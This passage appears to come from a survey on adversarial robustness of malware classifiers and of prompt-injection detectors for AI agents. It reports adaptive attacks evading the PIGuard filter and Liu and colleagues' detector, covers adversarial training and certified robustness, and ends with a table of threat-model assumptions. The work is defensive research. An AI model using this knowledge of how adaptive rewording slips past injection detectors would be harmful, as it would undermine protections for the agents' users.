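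Adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than fixed ones. On one benchmark, an existing filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 26.7% of adaptive ones succeed. Against Liu and colleagues' detector, before any adversarial training, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 8.0%. The detector also removed some harmless sentences, and the agent completed 57.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 65.8% with no defence.

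Adversarial training could bring the 8.0% down to zero with a modest further drop in completed tasks. The two versions gave nearly the same results, though paraphrasing usually kept the agent slightly more useful. This is surprising because the shifted embeddings needn't match any possible sentence. Results varied by setting. Training on attacks sharply cut their success in banking tasks with almost no loss of usefulness, but it achieved little in tasks on the software site GitHub and made the agent much less useful there. An owner therefore has to choose α using their own kind of text.

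### What a certificate covers

Adversarial training is tested against particular attacks, and a better attack may always exist. A certificate is a proof that, for a given input x, the model's answer stays the same for every x′ in a stated set. It doesn't prove that the answer is right, or that the set includes every input an attacker might use. For example, the digit model met its guarantee even when it kept its certified answer while people saw a different digit.

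Certificates for image classifiers usually cover any kind of change up to a small size. One similar method for program files splits the file into pieces, classifies each separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 pieces are classified as malicious and 30 as harmless. An attacker who alters 19 pieces can at most reduce the vote to 51 against 49, so the result is certified for changes to up to 19 pieces. But if the attacker can append 41 pieces that are classified as harmless, the vote becomes 71 to 70 for "harmless". Gimenez and colleagues object that limits on the size of a change suit malware badly, since an attacker can make a file as large as they like if it still runs.

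A monotonic detector's certificate covers changes of any size, but only of certain kinds, whereas a distance-based certificate covers any change up to a set size. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* takes an approach between these two, measuring distance by changes to a PDF's tree of objects instead of its bytes. Its classifiers also made attacks beyond the certified distance harder, though the certificate gives no guarantee there.

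### What a defender should state

A robustness figure means little unless the defender also states which property they assume the attacker must preserve, which changes they allowed, and what access the attacker had. The table gives these for four of the defences above.

| Defence | Assumed property | Allowed changes | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF detectors trained with conserved features fixed | The file shows the same malicious behaviour in a sandbox | Inserting, deleting and swapping objects | The detector's scores |
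| MalSets | The app still does its malicious job | Any addition, but no removal or disguise | Full |
| Detectors trained on REPLICANT | The app still does its malicious job | Adding code from a known collection | Full |
| Liu and colleagues' text detector | The agent still carries out the instruction | Any rewording of the inserted sentences | Repeated attempts against the defended agent |

MalSets and the REPLICANT-trained detectors differ in only one column, but that difference determines whether the protection still works when an attacker finds new code to add. An owner can also use the statement to decide when to test again. By adding functions, PhantomCall evaded a detector that had resisted changes to a program's bytes, and anyone relying on the earlier result would have needed to know that it covered only the bytes.
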